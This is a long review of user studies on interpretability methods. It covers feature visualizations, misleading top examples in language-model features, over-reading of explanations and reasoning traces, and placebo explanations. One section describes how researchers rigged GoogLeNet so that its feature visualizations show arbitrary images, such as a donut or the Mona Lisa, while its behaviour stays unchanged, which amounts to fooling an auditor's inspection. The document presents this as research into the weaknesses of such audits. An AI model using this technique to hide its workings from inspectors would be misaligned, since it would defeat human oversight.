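If people know what causes a unit to activate, they should be able to predict the effect of removing that cause. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) built a task on this idea in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*. They took a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each with a plain square covering a different spot. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the channel more.

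The researchers compared five conditions, with 50 crowd workers in each. People were right 60% of the time without reference images and 68% of the time with nine feature visualizations. Accuracy was 66–67% in the other three conditions, which used photographs, a mixture of photographs and feature visualizations, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. Only the condition without reference images differed significantly from the others.

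People could score 60% by using common sense, without knowing anything about the channel. Always picking the copy in which the main object is less covered would score about 63%, as would always picking the copy whose square hides the more uniform patch, such as a piece of blue sky. With the best reference images, people scored only about five points higher than these rules, which ignore the channel.

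Carelessness probably doesn't explain the participants' low scores. Two of the researchers who designed the task did it themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers. Scores also varied a lot by channel. People did well on one that apparently responds to a yellow and black pattern, but on most channels they scored close to chance or just above it.

This is fairly direct evidence against the claim that feature visualizations are better than photographs at showing people what causes a unit to activate. If the claim were true, people should have predicted the effect of the squares better with visualizations than with photographs. But the visualizations may still contain causal information that people failed to extract. A square of fixed size is also imprecise, because it may cover only part of the relevant thing, or several things at once.

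Accuracy with photographs was 92% in the first study and about 67% in this one. The two studies used different participants and channels, so the drop doesn't measure how much harder the second task is. But it is consistent with people recognising what kind of picture activates a unit without knowing which part of the picture matters.

### Larger networks and more natural images

GoogLeNet is an old network, and newer ones might have units that are easier to understand. A larger network could devote a separate unit to each concept instead of using one unit for several. Networks trained on more data also make decisions more like people's. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this with nine image models. The smallest was GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, and the largest had 89 million. Some had learned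 from about a million images and others from 400 million. More than 1,900 crowd workers did the task with two photographs and gave over 130,000 responses about 767 randomly chosen units.

Neither model size nor training data improved people's scores. With photographs as references, people scored around 80% for all the models, and slightly lower for the newest designs than for GoogLeNet. Feature visualizations helped less than photographs in every model for which the researchers made them.

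The comparison slightly favours GoogLeNet. Developers had tuned the visualization method mainly on that network, and the study took GoogLeNet units only from the last layer of each block, while it sampled more kinds of layer in most other models. Still, the differences between models were small. More importantly, accuracy fell dramatically when the researchers used less extreme test photographs, so the 80%, like the earlier 92%, is the accuracy on the easy version of the task.

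Other researchers tried to improve the images. By 2023, the standard method produced mostly noise on newer networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, noticed that these images contained much more fine-grained pattern than photographs do. Their method, MACO, treats an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which is how strong it is, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. People recognise objects mainly from the phases. MACO therefore fixes the magnitudes at their average over a large set of photographs and optimizes only the phases:

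x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))

Here F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels, r is the fixed set of magnitudes, and φ is the set of phases that the optimization adjusts.

Fel and colleagues tested the images on 174 people with a version of the covered-square task. The odds of a right answer were two to two and a half times as high for people who saw MACO images as for people who saw no images. Someone who would be right 60% of the time without images would be right about 75–79% of the time with MACO images. People who saw images made with the older method did not do significantly better than people who saw none.

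MACO images seem to help people, but this test was easier than the one in the GoogLeNet study. The units came from the output layer, where each one stands for a class such as broccoli or cowboy boots. A participant who recognised broccoli in the MACO image could often succeed by picking the photograph in which the broccoli was still visible. We can't tell from this test whether MACO also makes units in the middle of a network easier to understand, since there may be no familiar object to recognise there.

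The choice of wrong answer also mattered a lot. In a pilot with 42 people, Fel and colleagues placed the less harmful square as the earlier study had, and people without any images were right 83% of the time. The square was often on the background, which made the answer obvious. For the main experiment, they put it on a different object or on another part of the same object.

They also excluded 17 of the 191 people they recruited for scoring significantly below chance. Some may have misunderstood the instructions. But a person who consistently misreads feature visualizations would also score below chance, so this exclusion could have removed the people who over-interpret the images most.

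Fel and colleagues themselves caution that a realistic image isn't necessarily a good explanation. If a unit responds to something unnatural, an informative image may have to look unnatural too.

### Images unrelated to what a unit normally does

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues built networks whose feature visualizations showed whatever the researchers wanted (*Don't trust your eyes*, 2024). In one example, a unit responds to feathers, but its feature visualization shows a donut.

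To do this, they added a small classifier to GoogLeNet that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images. The two are easy to tell apart because optimization starts from noise and its images never look much like photographs. They then connected the new unit to two existing ones, a feather unit and a donut unit, and had the classifier control which connection was active. The new unit copies the feather unit when the input is a photograph and the donut unit when the input is synthetic. Optimization feeds the network only synthetic images, so it produces a picture of a donut.

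The researchers could do this for every unit in the last layer, and could make the images show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another method that needs no classifier, they gave all 512 units in one layer of a different network almost the same feature visualization without changing its accuracy.

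These tricks require access to the network's internals, so they mainly concern outside auditors, who may have to inspect a model that its developer has altered. But Geirhos and colleagues also found a problem in an ordinary GoogLeNet. They compared how its layers responded to the feature visualization for a class, to photographs of that class, and to photographs of other classes. In the first two thirds of the layers, the response to cat photographs was about as different from the response to a cat visualization as from the response to photographs of airplanes or pizza. Responses to the cat visualization and cat photographs became more similar only in the last third.

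They conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images. The result is strong evidence that the network processes the synthetic image differently than natural ones to arrive at "cat". It doesn't show that the image misrepresents what the final unit responds to, so someone who wants to know only that may still learn something from the image.

The third part of the paper is a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn from extremes. Suppose we know exactly which inputs activate a unit most and least, and that the two activations are f_max and f_min. If we guess the midpoint for every other input, we are never wrong by more than

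(f_max − f_min) / 2

Without strong assumptions about the unit, no way of predicting its activation from the least and most activating images can guarantee an error below half the unit's range. Imagine gradually changing the least activating image into the most activating one. One unit's activation stays at its minimum, f_min, until halfway and then climbs to its maximum, f_max. Another unit's activation climbs from f_min to f_max by halfway and stays there. The extremes are the same for both units, so we have to make the same prediction for the halfway image, and it will be wrong by at least half the range for one of them.

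Geirhos and colleagues argue that this doesn't conflict with the 82% accuracy that people achieved with feature visualizations. The theorem only rules out a guarantee, and a particular person's way of reading images may suit a particular unit. For every unit the person reads correctly, there could be another with the same feature visualization that they would read wrongly, and they currently can't know in advance which kind they have. Borowski and colleagues also used photographs selected from the extremes instead of random ones, which made the task easier than the one in the theorem.

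It is still unclear whether training on ordinary photographs tends to produce units that people read correctly. The experiments with people suggest that it often does, at least at the extremes. They provide much less evidence about the middle of a unit's range, where the theorem applies most strongly and where accuracy fell in the 2023 study.

The theorem also extends to photographs. Two units can have the same ten most activating photographs and behave differently on everything else.

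### How top examples mislead in language models

Researchers usually work out what a language-model unit responds to by reading the text that activates it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the sentences that activate a BERT neuron most can have one clear theme in one dataset and a different clear theme in another. Someone who used only one dataset would find a convincing concept and have no reason to suspect that it was incomplete.

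If we list the ten tallest things in a forest, they are all trees, and in a city they are all buildings. Each list has an obvious theme, even though we measured only height. Similarly, a dataset contains only a narrow slice of the sentences people could write in English, and a neuron's top examples have to come from that slice. BERT also tends to represent sentences on similar subjects in similar ways, so the sentences that activate a neuron most are likely to resemble each other. The researchers found the same illusion for weighted combinations of neurons.

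The sentences that activate a neuron most in one dataset may share a real theme, but it is a mistake to assume that the theme describes the neuron everywhere. An experimenter can include random sets of sentences to catch people who see patterns in noise, but needs text from a second dataset to catch people who generalise too far from a real pattern.

Sparse autoencoders should make this easier, because their features are meant to respond to one thing each. In January 2026, *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* examined labels that a separate language model had written for features of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model. One feature was labelled "references to coffee" but activated on the letters "coff" in general, including in "coffin". The researchers had Llama continue a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. Normally it soon mentioned a coffin, but with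 the feature suppressed it used words like "casket" instead. This suggests that the feature has more to do with the word fragment than with the drink.

Other labels had similar problems. A feature supposedly about exposure to hazards or influential experiences also activated on the exposure of a photograph. One labelled as referring to Morocco activated on other words containing "mor".

The way the examples were selected probably explains at least some of these labels. Most English words that start with "coff" are about coffee, so a handful of strongly activating passages could easily all mention coffee. A person who read the same passages might well have chosen the same label.

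Some features matched their labels better. Another coffee feature, from an earlier layer of the same model, activated on words such as "coffee" and "espresso" in English, and on coffee-related text in German and Japanese. It activated more strongly in sentences more closely related to coffee. The researchers chose their examples to illustrate possible problems and say the examples are not representative, so we can't use them to estimate how many labels are wrong.

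If all of a feature's top examples are about coffee, we can conclude that the text is usually about coffee when the feature is very active. People may also take the label to mean that the feature is active only when the text is about coffee, but a coffee feature can also activate on "coffin". Or they may assume that the feature is active whenever coffee comes up, but even the better coffee feature did not activate on "portafilter", "ristretto" or "crema". Researchers can't check either assumption by looking at more top examples. They need passages that activate the feature weakly, and passages about coffee that don't activate it at all.

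Labels are usually scored by how well a language model can use them to predict a feature's activations, so a good score does not show that a person could do the same. Borowski's task would be easy to adapt to test this with people, who would see a label and some top passages, then choose which of two new passages activates the feature more. Some pairs should be difficult, such as a sentence about a coffin and one about tea.

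Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, studied people who used labelled features, but did not ask them to predict when a feature would activate. Their web application, ELIA, displays the features involved in a language model's answer, along with two other kinds of analysis. A second language model labels the features from their top examples and explains the displays in plain language. Eighteen computer science students answered three multiple-choice questions about each kind of analysis. Even those with little experience of language models got 95% right. The students clearly understood what the application told them, but they could have done very well while believing a label as misleading as "references to coffee".

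## Do readers infer more than an explanation states?

The questions about ELIA couldn't show whether the students also came to believe things the application had not told them. To find out, an experimenter has to ask about information the explanation leaves out and count "you can't tell from this" as the right answer. When researchers did this with four common kinds of explanation, most people answered as if the missing information were there.

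### Asking about what is missing

Xuan and colleagues distinguish the information that an explanation states from the information that it leaves unspecified. They trained two models to predict a person's risk of disease. One was the logistic regression described earlier, which uses seven measurements. The other was a decision tree, which asks a series of yes/no questions and needed only three of them. They recruited 200 crowd workers in the UK, about four fifths of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Each worker saw four explanations of one of the models:

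- A feature importance chart ranks the measurements by how much the model relies on them overall.
- A decision surface is a map of how one person's prediction changes as two measurements vary and the rest stay fixed.
- A counterfactual explanation is a sentence giving the smallest change that would flip the prediction, such as a lower glucose level and BMI.
- The model architecture is the model itself, as an equation with its coefficients or as a tree diagram.

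For each explanation, people judged one statement about information it gave and one about information it left out. One explanation was a decision surface for glucose and BMI. One statement was that raising this person's glucose to 135, with everything else unchanged, would change the prediction from low risk to high risk. This is false, and readers can check it by finding the right point on the surface. The other statement was that BMI and glucose are the most influential of all seven measurements for this person's result. Readers can't tell from the surface whether this is true, because it doesn't show the other five measurements. The researchers had picked glucose and BMI at random from the measurements the model used.

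Every explanation was faithful to its model, so any mistake came from the reader. The researchers also presented each explanation as being about a different disease and patient, so people couldn't use what they had learned from one to fill gaps in another.

| Explanation | Right about stated information | Right about unspecified information | Were people who over-read it more confident than those who didn't? |
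|---|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% | No clear difference |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% | Yes |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% | No clear difference |
| Model architecture | 50% | about 27% | Yes |

The figures marked "about" are estimates calculated from the study's regression coefficients. Guessing at random among the three answers would be right 33% of the time, and people did worse than that for three of the explanations. "Cannot infer" was the right answer for four of the eight statements, but people chose it fewer than two times on average.

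### Easy to understand, easy to over-read

People understood the decision surface and the importance chart best and rated them the easiest to understand, but they also over-read these two the most. Xuan and colleagues therefore call comprehension a double-edged sword, and suggest that people assume a measurement is important because the explanation shows it.

That assumption is reasonable in ordinary conversation. If a bank clerk explains that a loan was refused because of the applicant's income and rent, the applicant can usually assume that those two things mattered most, because the clerk chose to mention them for a reason. The software that drew the map did not choose what to show in that way. *Beware the Rationalization Trap* warns that people who read explanations of language models similarly fill the gaps from their own understanding of the world and so reach wrong conclusions about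 the model.

The evidence that easier explanations are more misleading is weaker than the title of Xuan and colleagues' paper suggests. The study compared only four kinds of explanation, each with its own statements, and some statements may have been easier to misjudge than others. For unspecified information, only the counterfactual explanation differed significantly from the rest. Participants who understood the explanations better also weren't misled more. Those who scored well on stated information did about as badly on unspecified information as everyone else, and more educated participants did better on both. These results therefore don't justify making explanations harder to read.

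The scoring was also strict. A reader who thought BMI was probably one of the main factors couldn't answer "probably", and the study counted "true" as an error. The architecture is the least clear case because people saw the whole model, and whether that tells them which measurement matters most for one patient depends partly on what "matters most" means. The importance chart is a clearer case because it gives no information about direction, yet roughly four in five people still gave an answer about direction.

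The confidence ratings are more worrying than the errors, because people were only slightly less confident about unspecified information, where they did much worse. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average confidence was 72 for stated information and 67 for unspecified information. For stated information, people who answered correctly were more confident than those who didn't, with all four explanations. For unspecified information, people who answered correctly were less confident, significantly so for the importance chart and the architecture. A person's confidence is therefore some indication of whether they have read an explanation correctly, but not of whether they have inferred more than it states.

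Part of this reversal may come from the answer options. Someone who is unsure about a statement may choose "cannot infer" for that reason and be right by luck. Xuan and colleagues found that the least confident participants chose this option only slightly more often than average (1.95 times compared with 1.88). But that check compares participants with each other, and a participant could still have saved the option for the statements they found hardest.

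### The illusion of explanatory depth

People can also overestimate how well they understand a model without inferring any specific fact beyond what the explanation states. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described this overconfidence in 2002 and called it the illusion of explanatory depth. Their participants rated how well they understood devices and natural phenomena, then gave themselves lower ratings after having to explain them or apply what they knew. The illusion is stronger for how things work than for facts, such as the names of capitals, or procedures, such as baking. One suspected cause is that people who can name the parts of something feel they know how the parts work together.

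Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people who read model explanations. Participants acted as private lenders and saw a spreadsheet of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default from a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees (here, 100). Red cells marked values that raised the prediction relative to an average of 32%, and blue cells marked values that lowered it. For one applicant, having three or more dependents lowered the predicted risk by seven percentage points. These numbers are Shapley values, which assign each input a share of the difference between one prediction and the average prediction.

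Each Shapley value applies to one applicant. The forest can combine its inputs in complicated ways, so the same entry may matter a lot for one applicant and hardly at all for another. A reader who has seen how dependents affected the predictions in a few rows may feel that they know the general effect of dependents, which the spreadsheet doesn't show.

Chromik and colleagues had people rate their understanding from 1 to 7 at several points. Between ratings, they wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model works and took an eight-question test on its predictions for new applicants. Forty people did this on a video call with a moderator, and 107 did it alone online.

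| When people rated their understanding | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Both groups learned a little. The moderated group averaged 2.85 correct answers out of eight and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing. Most questions were hard because they required people to pick the right fifth of the risk scale, and wrong answers were closer to the correct answer than random ones would have been.

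Only the moderated group behaved like Rozenblit and Keil's participants, in that their ratings fell when they tried to explain the model. The online group spent less time writing, and their ratings hardly changed until they learned that they had got fewer than three of the eight questions right. That score shows that they had overestimated themselves. But it was reason enough to lower their ratings, so we can't conclude that trying to explain the model made them notice.

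It is also unclear how much of the illusion came from the explanations. The online group already rated their understanding at 4.33 after five minutes with the predictions alone, and that rating rose by only 0.42 after they saw the explanations. No comparison group completed the whole procedure without explanations. The best reading of the study may be that people start out too confident that they understand a model, and that explanations make them slightly more so.

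### Reading connections into reasoning text

A careful reader can notice that an importance chart has no plus or minus signs. Omissions in reasoning text are much harder to notice because its sentences seem to follow from one another, and readers supply the connections themselves, as they would with human writing. Levy and colleagues tested whether those connections match what the model's later sentences depend on.

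The researchers used solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B to grade-school maths word problems from the GSM8K dataset. They deleted one sentence from a reasoning text, kept the others, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. A language model then rated how similar the old and new versions were in meaning. If the later sentence changed substantially, the researchers counted the deleted sentence as a cause of it.

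In the sprint problem described earlier, the filler sentence therefore counts as a cause of the later sentence about the 60 metres, but the restatement of the problem doesn't.

In each of the study's 50 questions, people saw a problem and the text up to a target sentence, and were asked which of four earlier sentences would change the target if it were deleted. Only one of the four would. As a hint, people also saw how the changed sentence would begin.

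The answer scored as correct could be very odd. In one problem, Kylar buys 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of the price. The model calculates a total of $64, then writes a question about whether that is right. The most popular answer was that this question depended on the sentence calculating the discounted price, but the correct answer was the opening phrase, "Okay, let's see." Without that phrase, the model went straight on to state the total cost.

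The 80 participants averaged 29% correct, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the best of them got only 48%. A science background, more education, frequent use of AI and more time spent on a question made no difference. People did better on text from DeepSeek-R1 (38%) than on text from Qwen (21%). The Qwen score is below chance, so people chose wrong answers on those questions more often than they would have by guessing.

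On half of the questions, at least 50% of the participants chose the same answer, far more agreement than random guessing would produce. The shared answer was right on 10 of these 25 questions (40%), and someone guessing would do at least that well about 7% of the time. On the other 15, at least half of the participants chose the same wrong connection.

Levy and colleagues call this a shared illusion, which may go slightly too far. They made everyone choose one of the four sentences, whereas Xuan and colleagues let people answer that they couldn't tell. Some of Levy and colleagues' participants may have picked the likeliest-looking option without believing they could see how the model worked. People's intuitions about reasoning text mostly failed this test, but the study didn't measure how much people would trust those intuitions if they could decline to answer.

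### Is deletion a fair test?

The deletion test can miss causes when a text repeats a fact. If two sentences contain the same fact and the model needs only one of them, deleting either one alone doesn't change the model's output, so the test counts neither as a cause, even though deleting both might change the output a lot.

This happened in a problem where Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, and Seattle has 20. The target sentence says that Charleston would have 4 times 20. Most people picked the first sentence that states the "four times as many" fact. That choice was wrong, but the text repeats the fact just before the target, so the model still had it after the first sentence was deleted. People may well have identified the right fact and only picked the wrong mention of it.

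However, repetition doesn't explain the scored answer to the same question, which was the sentence that Seattle has 20 sheep. Deleting that sentence changed what the model wrote next, even though the number also appears in the problem and in an earlier sentence. Repeated facts can explain some of the readers' errors, but a reader who tracked every repetition would still have got this question wrong.

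The test may also treat a tiny influence as a decisive one. The researchers had the model always choose its most probable next word and ran everything on the same hardware, so any change had to come from the deletion. This shows that a sentence had some effect, but not how large it was. For example, after the calculation about the glasses, the model might be 51% likely to check its work and 49% likely to state the total. If deleting "Okay, let's see" reverses those figures, the next sentence changes completely, even though the probabilities moved by only two points. A participant who thought the phrase hardly mattered would score nothing despite being nearly right. Researchers could measure the size of the effect by having the model continue many times with some randomness, with and without the sentence.

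The problems were also very easy, because Levy and colleagues reasonably wanted people to concentrate on the connections rather than the maths. But all the facts are in the problem, and a capable model may hardly need its own text to solve it. If so, few sentences affect the answer much, and the "causes" that remain may often be small effects of filler sentences. In a harder problem, a later step may need a result that appears only once, and people might be better at spotting that kind of connection. Most people did spot a similar one here, recognising that "16 divided by 4 is 4" depended on the sentence that set out to calculate 25% of 16. Levy and colleagues expect the same failures on other kinds of problem, but they tested only this kind, with two open models.

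I would expect a better test to give a higher score than 29%, especially if it grouped repeated facts and ignored tiny effects.

That would show how well people can trace facts through a text. It would not justify treating the text as a record of what led to what, because an opening phrase can change the next step and a reader cannot see this from the text.

### What ratings of interpretability leave open

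It is easier to ask people how interpretable an explanation seems, and recent studies still do. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) showed 100 people questions about events that overlap in time, with answers and one of four kinds of reasoning text. One group saw DeepSeek-R1's original text, one saw GPT-4o-mini's summaries of it, and one saw GPT-4o-mini's explanations of it. The last group saw short, correct derivations that a program had assembled by extracting the relevant facts from each question's passage.

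People rated the original text lowest, at about 3.4 out of 5, and found it by far the most demanding to read. Yet when Bhambri and colleagues trained four small language models on each kind of text, three of them were most accurate when trained on the original. The researchers conclude that text can be good for training a model without being interpretable to people.

The ratings are weaker evidence of whether people understood a model. One item had people rate whether the reasoning helped them understand why the model reached its conclusion. The program's derivations scored highest on it, at 4.86, although they were assembled from the passage and recorded no model's reasoning. The faithfulness items covered whether the text had gaps and whether it agreed with the facts in the passage. A text can meet both criteria and still have nothing to do with how a model got its answer. These ratings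 measure plausibility, which matters because people use such text to decide what to believe. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) point out in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that language models don't guarantee correct solutions, so users have to decide whether to trust an answer.

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write captions for seven published model explanations, all charts or heatmaps. The 128 participants saw each one both with and without its caption, in one of two orders. On a scale from 1 to 5, captions raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96, and trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. People who seldom used such charts gained the most. The results were similar among the 75 participants who passed all the attention and honesty checks.

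Nobody tested whether the participants understood the charts better. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the captions may have improved understanding or only created an illusion of it. A higher rating could reflect either, since Hase and Bansal's ratings did not predict usefulness, and in Xuan and colleagues' study the explanations people found easiest were also the ones they over-read most.

Some of the extra trust may have had little to do with understanding. The researchers instructed the language model to say how the chart helps real users and to include any relevant accuracy improvements, so the caption for a heatmap of a circuit board ends with the statement that such heatmaps raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That is a good reason to trust the system even for a reader who doesn't understand the heatmap. People also spent only about 5% longer on pages with captions,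 a difference that was not statistically significant, although this caption is about 190 words long. Some may have skimmed it or read it instead of studying the chart.

The same caption could also reduce over-interpretation, because it states that the heatmap shows where the model detected an anomaly, but not why the anomaly occurred or what type of defect it is. Xuan and colleagues doubt that disclosing such limits is enough, because any explanation leaves out too much to list. They suggest pairing explanations that fill each other's gaps. Their true, false or "cannot infer" questions would be a simple way to test both disclosure and pairing.

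## What happens when the explanation is empty or the fault is planted?

In the caption study by Truss and colleagues, the only comparison was between a chart with a caption and the same chart without one. A page with a caption contains more information, but it also contains more text and looks more helpful, and either could raise a rating. An experimenter can separate the two by adding a third group that sees a placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but carries no information about the model. The total effect then splits in two:

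real − none = (placebo − none) + (real − placebo)

The first bracket is the effect of an explanation's appearance alone, and the second is the effect of the information it adds. The split works for any measure, including trust, confidence and accuracy.

A placebo can show that people respond to appearance, but not whether they reach the right conclusion from a real explanation. To test that, the experimenter needs to know the right conclusion, and with an ordinary network often nobody does. One way around this is to plant a fault, for example by training a network on photographs in which every bird has sky behind it, so that it learns to recognise the sky. If a reader then says that the network relies on the background, the experimenter knows the reader is right.

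### Empty reasons at a photocopier

In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, the psychologists Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) tested how people respond to empty reasons. An experimenter approached 120 adults who were about to use a photocopier at a New York university and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request, while others also heard an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as big if the experimenter had more.

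| People who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Big favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but had no effect when the favour was big. Langer and colleagues had predicted the second result, because they expected people to start paying attention once agreeing would inconvenience them.

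The experiment in the first row is weak evidence that people accept any sentence with "because" in it. Each group had about 15 people, so the gap between 60% and 93% is the difference between 9 people and 14. One of the two experimenters also knew the hypothesis. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) describes two later photocopier studies, with 42 and 96 people, and neither reproduced the result. People in those studies agreed less often when the reason was a poor one, such as not wanting to wait, so they must have been listening. The original three-way comparison is still a good design, and researchers have since used it to study AI.

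### Placebo explanations and trust

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) gave 30 people with an IT background a phone app that recommends meals. Their task was to plan a day's food for their mother, who wants to lose weight and dislikes salad, but the app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten used the app without explanations. Ten saw placebo explanations, such as a request to enter age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account". The other ten read that the algorithm uses these details to work out things like a minimum calorie intake and BMI, and saw how certain the system was.

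| Number of people out of 10 | No explanation | Placebo | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The second row matters most. Eight people felt that they had understood the data processing after reading sentences that didn't describe it, two more than after reading the real explanations.

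With ten people per group, a difference of two is meaningless, and Eiband and colleagues describe their results without testing them statistically. The gap between no explanation and either kind of explanation is much larger. But the app had no algorithm behind it. The researchers had fixed the recommendations in advance, so the "real" explanations described an imaginary system. The study therefore compared a vague text with a detailed one, rather than an uninformative text with a faithful one.

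The placebo also wasn't quite empty, because it included a promise that people would get the best result with the recommended meal, since the algorithm had calculated it. This explains nothing, but it gives people a reason to choose the salad. Three of the people who refused the salad mentioned the algorithm's promise of a better result. The comparison would have been cleaner if the placebo had left the promise out or the group without explanations had seen it too.

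In *Should We Trust (X)AI?*, Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues (2020) reviewed 21 comparative user studies from 2015 to 2019. They found that only two, including the salad experiment, varied how faithful the explanation was.

A much larger study, Li and Aral's *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), tested something close to a placebo in web search. The researchers showed 4,927 people in the United States answers from Google's AI search to nine questions, on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. One group saw the answers with links to references, and another saw the same answers without them. People rated each answer on five qualities, including accuracy and trustworthiness, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7. References raised the score by 0.09 points, a statistically significant but very small effect.

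In some answers, Li and Aral replaced one reference with a broken or irrelevant link and left the others alone. This changed the trust score by −0.02, with a 95% interval from about −0.05 to +0.01. One bad link therefore didn't detectably reduce trust, although it could have cancelled half of the small increase in trust that references produced. Nobody saw an answer whose references were all invalid, which would have been the true placebo. In their abstract, Li and Aral write that references increase trust "even when those links and citations are incorrect or hallucinated", which is a broader claim than the experiment supports.

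People may also not have known that the link was broken. They could find out only by clicking on it, and those who saw references clicked only about 0.3 times more per page than those who didn't. Since few people opened the links, most can't have misread them. The references worked as a sign that the answer could be checked.

### Why trust is not the same as a false belief

People can trust a system more without believing anything new about how it works, so trust in a placebo explanation doesn't by itself show over-interpretation. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, distinguish trust (an attitude) from reliance (a decision to use the system's advice) and trustworthiness (a property of the system). People may think an app that gives reasons was more carefully made, and this may even be a sensible guess. To show over-interpretation,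 Eiband and colleagues would have had to ask participants what the algorithm does with a person's weight and count how many gave a specific answer. Their question about whether people felt they understood comes closer to this than their questions about trust, but it doesn't show what people thought they had understood.

An uninformative explanation doesn't always make people more compliant. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had people judge, with help from an AI, whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Some saw "bogus" explanations, which were plausible but had low faithfulness. Fewer people followed the AI with these explanations than with none, and people tended to follow their own intuition. An explanation may give sceptical people something to disagree with, and far more people have opinions about pop songs than about how an app should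 calculate calories.

### A placebo test of accuracy, with language models as readers

A placebo is more informative when the study also measures accuracy. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, May 2026) used a placebo and measured accuracy, but its readers were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, not people. The results show how these two models respond to explanations and are at most a hint about human readers.

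The model predicted a household's electricity use one week ahead. Readers saw the forecast, the data behind it, the Shapley values and the model's usual accuracy. They then judged which of four ranges the forecast's percentage error fell into. Some also saw a written explanation of the forecast. The placebo was an equally fluent explanation of a different week's forecast.

| Written explanation | Accuracy | Average confidence (1–5) |
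|---|---|---|
| None | .450 | 3.81 |
| Real | .479 | 3.95 |
| Placebo | .458 | 3.90 |

The three accuracies did not differ significantly. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raises confidence, regardless of its content. The data suggest this but don't establish it. Confidence was clearly higher with real explanations than with none (p = .002), but the increase with placebos just missed the usual significance threshold (p = .051). Confidence didn't differ significantly between real and placebo explanations, but the content might still have contributed something.

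The task may also have been unsuitable. The error was in the second-smallest range for 29 of the 60 forecasts, so a reader who always chose that range would have been right 48% of the time, slightly more often than the readers with real explanations. An explanation of why the model forecast a certain number may contain no information about how wrong the number is. If so, a real explanation is no more useful for this task than a placebo, and we should expect readers to score the same with either.

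In another experiment, Lukassen and colleagues planted a fault by altering the past consumption figures so that they looked low in cold weeks and high in warm weeks. They had the model make new forecasts from the altered figures and asked the same two readers whether each forecast was reliable. The readers flagged 30% of the corrupted forecasts as unreliable when they had no written explanation, and 15% when they had one. Lukassen and colleagues describe this as a reduced ability to spot unreliable forecasts.

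Signal detection theory suggests another interpretation, that the explanation made readers more reluctant to call any forecast unreliable but barely changed how well they could tell good forecasts from bad ones. Readers also wrongly flagged 5% of the normal forecasts without an explanation and 1.7% with one. If we treat these as false alarms, d′ (how well readers told the forecasts apart) is 1.12 without explanations and 1.09 with them, while c (their reluctance to flag a forecast) rises from 1.08 to 1.58. The false-alarm rates are based on only six and four wrong flags, so d′ is imprecise. The distinction still matters in practice, because a reader who has become too reluctant may only need to hear that bad forecasts are common.

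### Data scientists and mislabelled charts

The best-known study of people reading altered explanations is *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020), which surveyed 197 professionals with experience of machine learning. Participants saw charts of a model that uses 1994 census data to predict whether somebody earns more than $50,000 a year. Half saw the normal charts. For the other half, the researchers rearranged the variable names so that the least important variables appeared most important and vice versa. Each participant used one of two common tools, one showing Shapley values and the other showing a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each variable.

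Like placebos, these charts test whether a reader's conclusions depend on what the chart shows. They aren't strictly placebos, because they contain information, although it is wrong.

Some people easily explained the rearranged charts. One wrote that a college education, a full-time job in the private sector, a civilian spouse and being white "indicates high income which makes actual sense". People told similar stories about the normal charts. One reasoned that the model was right to predict higher incomes for widowed people, because they are more likely to inherit. People can easily think of a reason why almost any fact about a person might go with a high income, so finding one easily is little evidence that the chart is right.

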